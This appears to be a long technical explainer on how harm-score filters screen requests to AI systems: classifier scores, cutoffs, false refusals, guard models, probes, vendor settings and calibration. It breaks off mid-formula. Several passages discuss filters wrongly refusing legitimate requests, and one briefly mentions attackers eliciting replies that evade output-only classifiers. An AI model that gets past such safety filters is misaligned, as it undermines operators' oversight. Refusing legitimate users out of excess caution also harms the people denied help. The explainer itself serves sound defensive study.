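# Refusing requests by harm score: how classifiers rank requests, where the cutoff is set, and how such filters fail

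## What a harm-score filter does with a request

A harm-score filter is software that screens the requests people send to an AI system. It gives each request a number, the harm score, and refuses any request whose score reaches a fixed cutoff, which most technical papers call a threshold. The score comes from a harm classifier, a model trained to score text higher the more likely, or the more clearly, it falls under a harm policy, the written list of what the system should not help with. The filter is separate from the model that writes the answers, and many filters also check the answers before the user sees them. Part of the appeal is that a filter works without retraining that model. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) points out that teams building products on a language model often get it as a finished service they cannot retrain, so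 they put safeguards around it instead.

Suppose a nurse asks a chat assistant how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. A patient has just told her that he swallowed a whole packet, but she is in a hurry and leaves that out. Her request is legitimate, but somebody planning a suicide or a poisoning might send the same words. Requests like this are called dual-use requests.

Her text goes to the classifier, which returns a harm score of, say, 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter compares 0.62 with the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 she gets a refusal, and with a cutoff of 0.8 her question goes on to the answering model. Her profession, her reason for asking and the patient in the next room play no part unless they appear in the text that the classifier reads. The whole rule fits on one line:

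refuse if s(x) ≥ t

Here x is the text, s(x) is its harm score and t is the cutoff. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a platform for screening the inputs and outputs of language models, uses the same rule with different notation. Its score comes from a guard model, a language model fine-tuned or prompted to classify harm. The score is the probability of the word "unsafe" when the only alternative is "safe".

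The two cutoffs in the example come from Abdulkadir's small student project, which screened replies. A program replaced the model's reply with a stock refusal when the probability of harm reached 0.5 in the mode Abdulkadir named "mild" and 0.8 in the one he named "strict". The names are the wrong way round for this rule, since a higher cutoff blocks less.

The form of a refusal depends on the product. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, when the classifiers decline a request before any output, the developer receives a normal response with no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and, usually, the name of a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic lists five areas and warns that harmless or beneficial work can also trigger the classifier for four of them.

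### Ranking requests and cutting the ranking

The rule combines two jobs that people easily confuse. The classifier ranks requests by score, and people decide where to set the cutoff. In a ranked list of one day's requests, a question about the normal dose of a painkiller would be near the bottom, the nurse's question somewhere in the middle, and a message from a man who names the relative he wants to poison near the top.

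Ranking requests well doesn't make up for a badly set cutoff, or the reverse. If the nurse's question scores 0.62 and a malicious request scores 0.55, any cutoff t that catches the malicious request also catches the nurse's question. Only a better classifier can fix that. Even with a perfect ranking, someone would still have to decide whether to refuse the top 1% of requests or the top 10%, which depends on how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a harmful answer.

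In *Moderation*, the guide to its free classifier, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". In a sample result from the guide, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. OpenAI's yes-or-no flag is on for violence and off for graphic violence, so the company has set its own cutoffs, but developers also get the raw scores and can set different ones.

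Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation* describes a tool that, by default, blocks a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold the developer sets. Because either condition is enough, the developer can make the filter stricter than OpenAI's own flagging but not looser. OpenAI warns that it will keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies relying on the scores, such as a developer's threshold, may need recalibration when it does.

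### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

A request is either harmful or legitimate, and the filter either stops it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a filter cutoff of 0.5.

| | Filter stops the request | Filter lets the request through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct stop: 90 | Miss: 10 |
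| Legitimate request | False refusal: 198 | Correct pass: 9,702 |

A miss is a false negative of the filter and a false refusal is a false positive. The nurse is one of the 198.

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that score at or above the cutoff, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that score at or above the cutoff, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of stopped requests that are harmful, 90 out of 288, or about 31%. The operating point is the pair of recall and false positive rate that a given cutoff produces, which for this filter is 90% recall at a 2% false positive rate.

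In this example, more than two in three refusals are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because harmful requests are so rare that 2% of the legitimate requests outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. The share of requests that are harmful, or base rate, varies a great deal with what the policy covers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier that OpenAI built for its own traffic. About 3.4% of texts sampled at random from that traffic fell under at least one of the classifier's categories, but only 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm and 0.017% included threatening hate. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate ones would have a precision of about 61% at a base rate of 3.4%. At 0.04%, its precision would fall below 2%, so more than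 98 of every 100 refusals would hit a legitimate request, although the filter would be just as good at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

Overall accuracy, the share of all requests that the filter handles correctly, hides this. A filter that never refused anything would be 99% accurate on the 10,000 requests in the table. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers. Agreement between labeller and auditor could look arbitrarily high because nearly every text was harmless and easy to label. They switched to a measure that counts only texts that somebody labelled as undesired or that the model rated more than 50% likely to be undesired.

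Lowering the cutoff t can only add requests to the stopped group, so recall and the false positive rate either rise or stay the same. *OpenGuardrails* describes higher cutoffs as raising precision, and they usually do, but precision can fall if a few legitimate requests have the highest scores. Small tests can also seem to show a higher cutoff letting less through. Abdulkadir tried two cutoffs on 50 requests for malicious code, with no added safety instructions, and counted harmful results in 44% of cases at 0.5 and 38% at 0.8, a difference of three replies. The higher cutoff should have let more through, but the model generated new replies for each setting, so the two cutoffs were not tested on the same texts. The classifier that blocked replies also judged the results.

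All of these rates depend on knowing which requests were harmful. People decide this by reading samples and labelling them, and Markov and colleagues describe the lines between their categories as inherently subjective. They held regular sessions with their labellers to settle borderline cases. Even so, a labeller who sees only the nurse's one-sentence question might mark it as harmful, and the refusal she received would then go into the table as a correct stop.

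### Refusals that have no cutoff

If the operator had set the cutoff at 0.8, the nurse's question would have reached the answering model, but the model might still have refused it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests themselves. Anthropic, for example, shapes how its models respond by training them with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document on the values and behaviour it wants from them. Such training gives the model a disposition, but no harm score that an operator can read and compare with t. The model composes a reply, which may be a refusal, an answer with a warning, or a question to the nurse about what has happened.

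For operators, the main practical difference between a harm-score filter and trained refusal is that the filter is easier to adjust. If it refuses too many requests from nurses, the operator can raise the cutoff and know in advance that refusals will not go up. With trained refusal, the developer has to retrain the model or give it different instructions, then test it to learn what else has changed.

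A refusal by the filter and a refusal by the model itself can look alike from outside. The table of refusal types in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases: a classifier's refusal carries the stop reason "refusal", a request that fails a technical or copyright check gets an error code, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for one particular model, also distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, but it gives both the same stop reason and uses a category field to show which classifier blocked the request. Anyone who measures how often a system refuses by reading only the replies will probably count the filter's refusals and the model's together.

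A keyword list has no cutoff because it only checks whether a request contains a listed word. If "lethal" is on the list, the filter blocks a nurse's question that uses the word, along with every toxicology lecture and crime novel that does. The matches have no scores to rank them by, so the operator cannot block only the worst half and has to add or delete words instead.

A classifier is supposed to judge the words of a request together, but it can end up reacting to single words, as a keyword list would. Markov and colleagues found that their model gave high hate and violence scores to text containing words such as "black", when it should have distinguished hatred of black people from dislike of black cats. They wrote extra training examples to correct this but reported that some bias remained.

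### Where the method came from

Email spam filters used the same rule long before chat assistants existed. They scored each message by how much it resembled known spam and moved it to a junk folder if the score passed a cutoff. Operators had to weigh the same two errors, false positives (a bank's letter sent to the junk folder) and misses (an advertisement left in the inbox).

Filters scored online comments before they scored requests to AI systems. Google's Perspective API rates comments for websites and publishers. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), a paper on one of the early guard models, it returns probabilities for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. *SoK* (2022), a survey of content moderation on social media, found that most academic studies of hate speech and toxicity rely on it. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that others are likely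 to leave the conversation. That definition suits comments, where the harm lies in the text itself, but it fits requests to an AI system poorly, because a poisoner might ask as politely as the nurse does and the harm usually lies in what the answer would make possible.

OpenAI's content filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, used a language model to label text 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. Developers posted their versions of OpenAI's sample code in forum threads such as *Content-Filter JS code*. In these versions, when the label was 2, the program compared the logarithm of that label's probability with a fixed cutoff. If the value fell short, the program used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. A logarithm rises with the probability, so this is the rule above, "refuse if s(x) ≥ t", on a different scale. *ProdRev* (2025), a paper on summarising customer reviews, writes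 this step as a formula and uses it to discard unsafe reviews.

The scale confused people. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*, Osho posted a list of animals that the filter had labelled unsafe with a value just above the cutoff. The first reply said that a value above the cutoff meant the text was fine. A later reply corrected this and explained that the values are negative, so a value closer to zero means the unsafe label is more probable.

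The filter also flagged other harmless texts. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) describes a wholly positive statement that set off the warning, apparently because it contained the word "lesbian". In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, a user named Cosmin reported that the filter had flagged a harmless text he wrote in Romanian, and wondered whether it had mistaken an everyday Romanian word for an English obscenity. OpenAI had accepted such errors on purpose. When Giada asked about the design in *How does the content filter work*, someone replying on the company's behalf said that the filter erred on the side of caution.

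OpenAI then moved developers to the Moderation endpoint, introduced in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. The endpoint gives a separate score for each kind of harm instead of one of three labels. It first ran on the classifier that Markov and colleagues describe, which OpenAI has since replaced with one derived from the language model GPT-4o, as Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI moderation* notes. The new classifier reads images as well as text. Markov and colleagues' paper has eight categories, *Llama Guard* lists eleven for the service in 2023, and OpenAI's current guide has thirteen. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a newer guard model that again uses three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe.

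## How a classifier turns a request into a score

The nurse's 0.62 came from a classifier trained to answer one question about a text. A classifier trained on a different question would have scored her words differently. The question may be about topic (is this about biology?), morality (would most people call this wrong?) or policy (does the sender want help that a written policy prohibits?).

The scores below are invented. They assume a policy that prohibits help with obtaining dangerous biological material and nothing else.

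| Request | About biology? | Morally wrong? | Seeks prohibited help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how the influenza virus enters a human cell | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A husband asks for help writing a lie to hide an affair | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| A buyer asks politely how to get a restricted toxin without a licence | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, a filter using the topic scores refuses only the student, one using the morality scores refuses only the husband, and one using the policy scores refuses only the buyer. Lowering the cutoff to 0.7 would make the topic and morality filters refuse the buyer too, but the topic filter would still refuse the student and the morality filter would still refuse the husband, since each scores higher than the buyer.

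Commercial classifiers often mix these questions. In its Moderation endpoint guide, OpenAI defines the "violence" category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which is close to a topic. That is why the frame from the war film scored so high. The "illicit" category covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, which is much closer to prohibited help. OpenAI also warns that the classifier can flag a refusal if it discusses the harmful subject.

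### Classifiers for right and wrong

In 2020 and 2021, several research groups trained models to make moral judgments. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something he did, and the model predicts whether he clearly should not have done it. Paid online workers wrote the short scenarios, and other workers labelled them again. The researchers discarded any scenario on which the workers largely disagreed. They also assumed that the text contained everything relevant, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have had a good reason.

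These rules would probably exclude the nurse's question, because the right label depends on something she left out and labellers would likely disagree about it. A model can therefore do well on ETHICS without being good at judging dual-use requests.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. It predicted the right judgment for 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Its output could also change with context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its developers also reported pervasive biases and inconsistencies.

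A third project put a moral score behind a fixed cutoff. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, annotated the source code of 25 text adventure games, marking which actions were immoral and how badly. They then trained a program to play the games. For each action a in a context c, such a program keeps an estimate Q of the future game score that the action will bring. The researchers subtracted a penalty from it:

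Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is the immorality score from a classifier trained on ETHICS, and τ is the cutoff. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ, the size of the penalty, to 10, which was large enough in practice to ban any action scoring above the cutoff. This is the refusal rule from the previous section applied to moves in a game, except that the inequality is strict.

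The penalty cut immorality per episode, measured as the summed severity of harmful acts, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of the game completed hardly changed (3.68% before, 3.64% after). Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting γ · f(a) from every action, without a cutoff. Immorality was 2.42 and completion 3.08%, both worse than with the cutoff. They attributed this to noise in the scores. If two harmless moves score 0.1 and 0.2 and γ is 10, they lose 1 and 2 points without a cutoff, so small errors by the classifier change which move the program prefers. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, neither move would be penalized.

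When the researchers replaced the classifier with their own annotations, immorality fell to 0.13. Most of the immoral acts that remained under the penalty therefore resulted from errors by the classifier, which answered only 63.4% of a harder set of ETHICS questions correctly.

These models all judge conduct that somebody describes, but a request filter has to judge what an answer would make possible. The nurse's question, for example, describes no conduct. An operator may also be willing to help with things most people think are wrong, such as the husband's lie.

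### Policies, labels and synthetic examples

A policy classifier starts from a written policy that labellers can apply. Markov and colleagues wrote one for OpenAI in 2022 that lists exceptions as well as prohibitions. Sex education does not count as undesired sexual content, and quoting a hateful statement in order to comment on it does not count as hate. "I will kill you" counts as violence, even though the same sentence might be unobjectionable in a novel.

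Since harmful texts are rare, labelling a random sample wastes most of the labellers' time. Markov and colleagues had their latest model score a large sample of traffic, then sent the labellers a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way fell under at least one category, compared with 3.4% of random texts. To find wrong labels, they split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They then audited a sample of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of that sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

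A larger model can do some of this work. HarmAug-Guard, a classifier with 435 million parameters, learned from a safety model with more than 7 billion, according to its Mozilla.ai documentation page. Its developers also had a language model write harmful instructions as training examples. Such a classifier takes much less computation to run than the larger model, but it will probably learn some of the larger model's mistakes.

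Synthetic examples, which a model writes for training, help most where real ones are scarce. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write texts about self-harm before they had any from their own traffic. Adding 69,000 carefully built synthetic examples to their public training data raised the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC shows how precise the classifier stays as recall rises, and its maximum is 1. For self-harm, the same examples raised it only from 0.063 to 0.086, but adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.621. When the researchers tried a much larger quantity of generated text, labelled only by what they had asked GPT-3 to write, the classifier got worse.

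Later developers have relied far more on synthetic data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic starts with written lists of permitted and prohibited content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the prohibited list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists, then replies to them. Another model removes any replies that are refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the remaining examples to produce more, and add harmless requests collected from contractors.

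When a model writes training examples from the developers' lists, labeling them takes almost no extra work because the developers know which list each example was written for. When a new danger appears, they can edit the lists and generate the data again. But the requests a model writes may differ from those people actually send, so a classifier could perform well on synthetic requests and badly on real ones.

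### How the wording moves the boundary

Suppose one policy prohibits "instructions for poisoning a person" and another prohibits "information about lethal doses". Labellers would probably pass the nurse's question under the first policy but would have to mark it as harmful under the second. After training on thousands of such labels, the first policy's classifier might score her question 0.2 and the second's might score it 0.9. The score of 0.9 would rank her question among the most harmful requests of the day before anyone had set a cutoff. A cutoff high enough to let it through would also let through many other requests.

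A single phrase in a definition can change what it covers. OpenAI's 2022 policy exempted neutral depictions of violence in context. Its current one-line definition of violence has no such exemption, so read literally, it covers an ordinary news report of a stabbing. OpenAI's labellers may well work from longer instructions that still exempt such reports, but a developer who sees only the definition can't tell.

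Which classifier scores best also depends on the policy used to label the test data. On texts labelled under OpenAI's policy, Markov and colleagues' classifier scored higher than Google's Perspective API in every category that both covered, with an AUPRC of 0.797 against 0.691 for hate. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, Perspective scored higher, with 0.977 against 0.930. The categories matched only approximately in several of these comparisons, but the results suggest that a classifier that scores low on a benchmark may just have learned a different policy.

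The permitted list matters as much as the prohibited one, and Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting false refusals. A classifier trained on many prohibited chemistry requests and very little chemistry homework can get most of its training examples right by flagging every request about chemistry.

Some guard models take the policy as part of their input. *Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai's catalogue of safety classifiers, includes several that judge a text against rules the operator supplies. The operator can then change the scores by editing the policy, without new labels or training.

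### One output per category

The classifier behind the first version of OpenAI's Moderation endpoint was adapted from a small GPT model. A GPT model normally ends in a layer that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Markov and colleagues replaced that layer with eight small networks, one for each category of harm.

To score a text, the GPT model first turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the text as a whole. Each of the eight networks reduces this vector to 256 numbers and then to a single number z, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The usual last step in such a design is the sigmoid function, which squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

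σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 becomes 0.5, a z of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a z of −2 becomes about 0.12.

Each category has its own network, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. A threat against an ethnic group can score high for both hate and violence. The researchers also tried a single network with eight outputs, but it needed more parameters and the categories interfered with one another.

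OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data and test results of a more recent model, but not its architecture. The model ranks texts much better in some categories than in others. In tests from September 2024 on public data, its AUPRC was 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the gap may arise because AUPRC tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test set.

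A score of 0 sometimes means that the model did not check the category. Seven of the thirteen categories cover only text, and the endpoint returns 0 for each of them if a developer sends an image by itself. A photographed page of instructions for a crime would therefore get a score of 0 in the illicit category.

### Guard models

Guard models give their verdict in words. At every step, such a model gives each token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that rises with the token's chance of coming next. To get a harm score, the filter puts the policy and the request into a template that ends exactly where the verdict belongs. It then reads the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", turns them into probabilities and computes the same score as *OpenGuardrails*:

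s(x) = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Suppose the nurse's question produces a logit of 3.5 for "unsafe" and 3.0 for "safe". The probability of each word is proportional to e raised to its logit, which is about 33.1 for "unsafe" and 20.1 for "safe". The question's score is 33.1 / (33.1 + 20.1), or about 0.62. The other words in the vocabulary don't change the score, because they scale both probabilities by the same factor.

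The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the formula gives the same result as σ(3.5 − 3.0). If the model writes the likelier of the two words, it is using a cutoff of 0.5, because it writes "unsafe" whenever that word has the higher logit. With a cutoff of 0.8, the logit for "unsafe" must be higher by about 1.39. The difference for the nurse's question is 0.5, so the model would label it "unsafe", but its score would still fall below the 0.8 cutoff.

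A developer could instead ask the model to state how confident it is. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared the two methods on detecting unsafe text and on detecting false statements in answers. Scores read from the logits did much better when the researchers allowed a false positive rate of only 1%. At that rate, stated confidence caught nothing at all on several datasets. (Letting the model reason before its verdict changes the scores too, an effect that belongs with the question of what a score means.)

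The formula also works for classifiers that don't generate text. Mozilla.ai's post *Introducing any-guardrail* distinguishes generative guard models from encoder classifiers, which score a text directly. HarmAug-Guard is an encoder with one output for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and its harm score is the share of the probability assigned to "unsafe".

### Linear probes

The answering model has to process the request anyway, and a linear probe makes use of that work. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry what the model has worked out so far. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compute a score from them with one line of arithmetic:

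s(x) = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, from one layer or several joined together, and W is a list of weights of the same length. Wᵀψ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The number b shifts the total up or down. Training a probe means finding the W and b that give high scores to examples labelled harmful and low scores to the rest.

For example, three activations (a realistic list would be much longer) might be 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.8. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 1.2, −0.4 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4. If b is 0.1, the total is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the same as the nurse's score.

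A probe adds negligible computation, according to Cunningham and colleagues, because the answering model has already computed the activations. A separate guard model has to process the whole text again. But a probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it works to the extent that they already reflect the harm. It also needs access to them, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use one. Replacing the answering model normally means training a new probe, since the old weights fit the old model's activations.

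Each label used to train these probes covers a whole exchange of request and reply, but the probes score every token. A single odd token could push the score over the cutoff, so the developers smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens.

### Several scores, one decision

Suppose a classifier with separate categories gives the nurse's question 0.62 for self-harm, 0.30 for violence and 0.15 for illicit advice. The filter has to turn these into one decision. The simplest way is to take the highest score and compare it with a single cutoff:

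refuse if max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ≥ t

With t at 0.5, the nurse gets a refusal. The alternative is to give each category k its own cutoff and refuse if any score reaches it:

refuse if sₖ ≥ tₖ for at least one k

A hospital could raise the self-harm cutoff to 0.9 and leave the others at 0.5. The nurse's request would then get through, and the filter would be as strict as before about illicit advice. Using only the maximum score applies the same cutoff to every category.

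*OpenAI Moderations API*, a page in the documentation for NVIDIA's filtering software, describes a simple check and a detailed one. The simple check relies on OpenAI's overall flag, so OpenAI sets the cutoffs. The detailed check applies the developer's own rules to individual categories.

The maximum is easier to run, but it treats a 0.6 for harassment and a 0.6 for sexual content involving minors as equally good reasons to refuse, which few operators would accept. The two scores may also reflect different likelihoods of harm unless the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often texts are harmful.

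Another problem with both methods is that each added category brings its own false refusals. If each of thirteen categories wrongly stops 0.2% of legitimate requests, the filter can stop up to 2.6% of them, or fewer if the categories wrongly stop some of the same requests. An operator who tests categories one at a time could be satisfied with each and still end up with a filter that refuses too much.

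### Context outside the request

"How long does it take to work?" is harmless after a question about baking yeast but alarming after one about overdoses. A classifier that receives only the latest message has to give it the same score in both conversations. With the earlier messages included, it can score them differently, just as Delphi could judge the killing of a bear differently when the description included the reason.

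When the nurse sends her question, the classifier has to predict what a helpful answer would contain. Once the model has replied, the classifier can check the answer itself. A reply that tells her to call a poison centre at once is fine, but a reply to the same question that explains how to ensure a death is not.

Scoring only the reply would create the opposite gap. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to write replies that looked harmless unless read alongside the request, and they had better results with a classifier that reads both. HarmAug-Guard can also score a request alone or with its reply. *WildGuard*, another page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a guard model that makes three judgments at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The refusal judgment helps with the problem OpenAI warns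 about, because an operator can ignore a flag on a reply that only declines to help.

OpenAI's endpoint can return scores for the request and the reply together, but only after the model has finished writing. If an application shows the reply word by word, the user may have read all of it before the scores arrive. When a model uses an outside tool, such as a search engine, the scores cover what the model sends to the tool and what the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description, which the model also receives.

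### Which classifiers expose a score

By late 2026, Mozilla.ai's catalogue listed 17 classifiers under content safety alone. Classifiers differ in what they return, and an operator can set a cutoff only if the output includes a number. In an example in *Safety guardrails*, from the documentation of the programming library Mellea, IBM's Granite Guardian gives a score of 0.9997 to a message urging the assistant to drop its restrictions, and the program compares this score with a cutoff of 0.5. Meta's guard model writes "safe", or "unsafe" and the codes of the violated categories, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*.

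| Classifier | What the operator normally gets | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 13 category scores from 0 to 1, with flags | Score |
| HarmAug-Guard | Probability of "unsafe" | Score |
| IBM's Granite Guardian, through Mellea | One number for the chosen risk | Score |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Probability from the logits of "Yes" and "No" | Score |
| Microsoft's Azure moderation service | Severity from 0 to 7 in four categories | Tiers |
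| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Tiers |
| Llama Guard | Safe or unsafe, with codes from 14 categories | Label |
| WildGuard | Three yes-or-no judgments | Label |

Tiers restrict where an operator can put the cutoff. Qwen3Guard's three labels leave two places to cut, one on each side of "controversial", and eight severity levels leave seven. If legitimate requests fall into the same tier as harmful ones, the operator can't separate them by moving the cutoff.

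An operator can compute a score from some models that output a label. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard have downloadable weights, so an operator who runs one of them can read the logits behind its label and apply the formula for guard models. With a hosted service, the operator gets only what the provider chooses to return.

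## What the score means: order, probability and severity

A harm score of 0.8 can describe a request's order (it ranks above a request scored 0.7), its probability of being harmful (80%) or the severity of the harm (it would be severe). A score can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. A filter needs only the order to be right to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. But if an operator sets the cutoff at 0.8 in order to refuse requests with at least an 80% chance of being harmful, the probabilities must be right too.

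### Squaring every score

Suppose an engineer squares every score before it reaches the filter. The nurse's 0.62 and the malicious request's 0.55 come from the first section, and the other scores below are invented.

| Request | Original score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| A man names the relative he wants to poison | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The nurse's question | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| A malicious request in vague wording | 0.55 | 0.30 |
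| A question about the normal dose | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. A cutoff of 0.5 on the original scores stops the top three requests, and a cutoff of 0.25 on the squared scores stops the same three. In general, for a non-negative score s and cutoff t, s ≥ t exactly when s² ≥ t². The operator can therefore stop any set of requests that a cutoff on the original scores would stop, by squaring that cutoff. The same holds for any formula that always gives a higher result for a higher score, if the operator also applies it to the cutoff.

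Squaring does ruin calibration. If the original scores were calibrated, 80% of the requests that scored 0.8 were harmful. Those requests now score 0.64, but 80% of them are still harmful, so anyone who reads the new score as a probability will underestimate how likely a request is to be harmful. If the engineer also leaves the cutoff at 0.5, both the nurse and the sender of the malicious request will get answers.

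Common test results can't reveal this problem. AUPRC, the measure OpenAI reports for its classifier, depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all would leave it unchanged.

### Likely harm and severe harm

A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels learns, at best, how likely a labeller is to say yes. Labellers readily agree that a crude insult is harmful, so it might score 0.97. They would probably disagree about a question on how a virus spreads, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, so it might score 0.30. A filter with a cutoff of 0.8 blocks the insult and allows the virus question, even though the insult can hurt one person's feelings and the question could, at worst, contribute to an epidemic.

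In an example from *Safety settings*, Google's guide to the filters on its Gemini models, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though many readers would find the slashing more severe.

An operator can account for severity by setting a lower cutoff for the categories with the worst harms, or by using a classifier that scores severity separately. The operator can also weigh the probability of harm against its severity, but only if a score of 0.30 means a 30% chance of harm.

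### What the vendors' settings act on

Google, Microsoft and Amazon let developers adjust their filters by choosing a level such as "medium" instead of a number, but the same word can mean different things. The table compares their documentation as of 2026.

| Service | What the setting acts on | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Probability | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models |
| Gemini models through Google Cloud | Probability or severity, whichever reaches the chosen level | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models |
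| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Severity | Blocks medium and high |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence that the text is harmful | Probably medium |

Suppose a developer blocks everything rated medium or above, and the classifiers correctly rate the insult as very likely harmful but mild, and the virus question as unlikely to be harmful but potentially severe. A filter that acts on probability blocks only the insult, while one that acts on severity blocks only the virus question. Google Cloud's default method blocks both, because either score is enough to block a request.

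Google Cloud returns both a probability score and a severity score. In a sample output from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked reply scores 0.95 for probability (high) and 0.43 for severity (medium) on dangerous content. On hate speech, it scores 0.11 for probability (negligible) and 0.28 for severity (low). If the developer had set the filter to block hate speech at low and above, the severity score alone would have been enough to block the reply. Developers who use Google Cloud's web console instead of writing code can set only the probability level.

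In another sample from the same guide, the developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter is on a strict setting, with every category set to block at low and above, and it blocks the reply as harassment with a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31.

Google's Gemini API used to block by default anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, according to an earlier version of its guide. The current guide lists the adjustable filters as off by default because of what Google calls the model's "inherent safety", although some filters, such as the one for content that endangers children, always stay on. Google Cloud's guide also describes the filters as off by default for recent models, but a list further down the page still gives "medium and above" as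 the default. Google does not update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, so a developer's cutoff keeps the same meaning until the developer changes models, unlike a cutoff based on OpenAI's scores.

Microsoft sorts texts into four levels of severity: safe, low, medium and high. It labels texts at the "safe" level but never blocks them. Microsoft blocks texts at medium and above by default when developers use text models from its catalogue through a serverless API, meaning that Microsoft runs the servers. The developer interface can return severity on a finer scale from 0 to 7, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Azure Content Safety*.

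Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts texts by confidence into none, low, medium and high, according to its *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS's technical reference says that high confidence that a statement is hateful means the likelihood of hateful content "is high", so the setting acts on probability, which AWS calls confidence. Developers can choose different levels for requests and replies, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The default in the table is less certain than the others because it comes from a vendor of cloud-management software, Turbot, whose page *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* gives medium as the console's default for the five categories of harmful content.

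The scales also run in opposite directions. "High" is the strictest filter strength on Amazon's service, while "block only high" is the most lenient setting on Google's, short of turning the filter off.

### Measuring calibration

A level such as "medium" or a score such as 0.8 can guide decisions about risk only if somebody has checked how often texts with that rating turn out to be harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a classifier's confidence with how often it is right.

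Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. With a cutoff of 0.5, a request that scores 0.9 gets the label "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.9, and a request that scores 0.1 gets the label "safe", also with a confidence of 0.9. To compute the ECE, researchers sort the test examples into bins by confidence and add up the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

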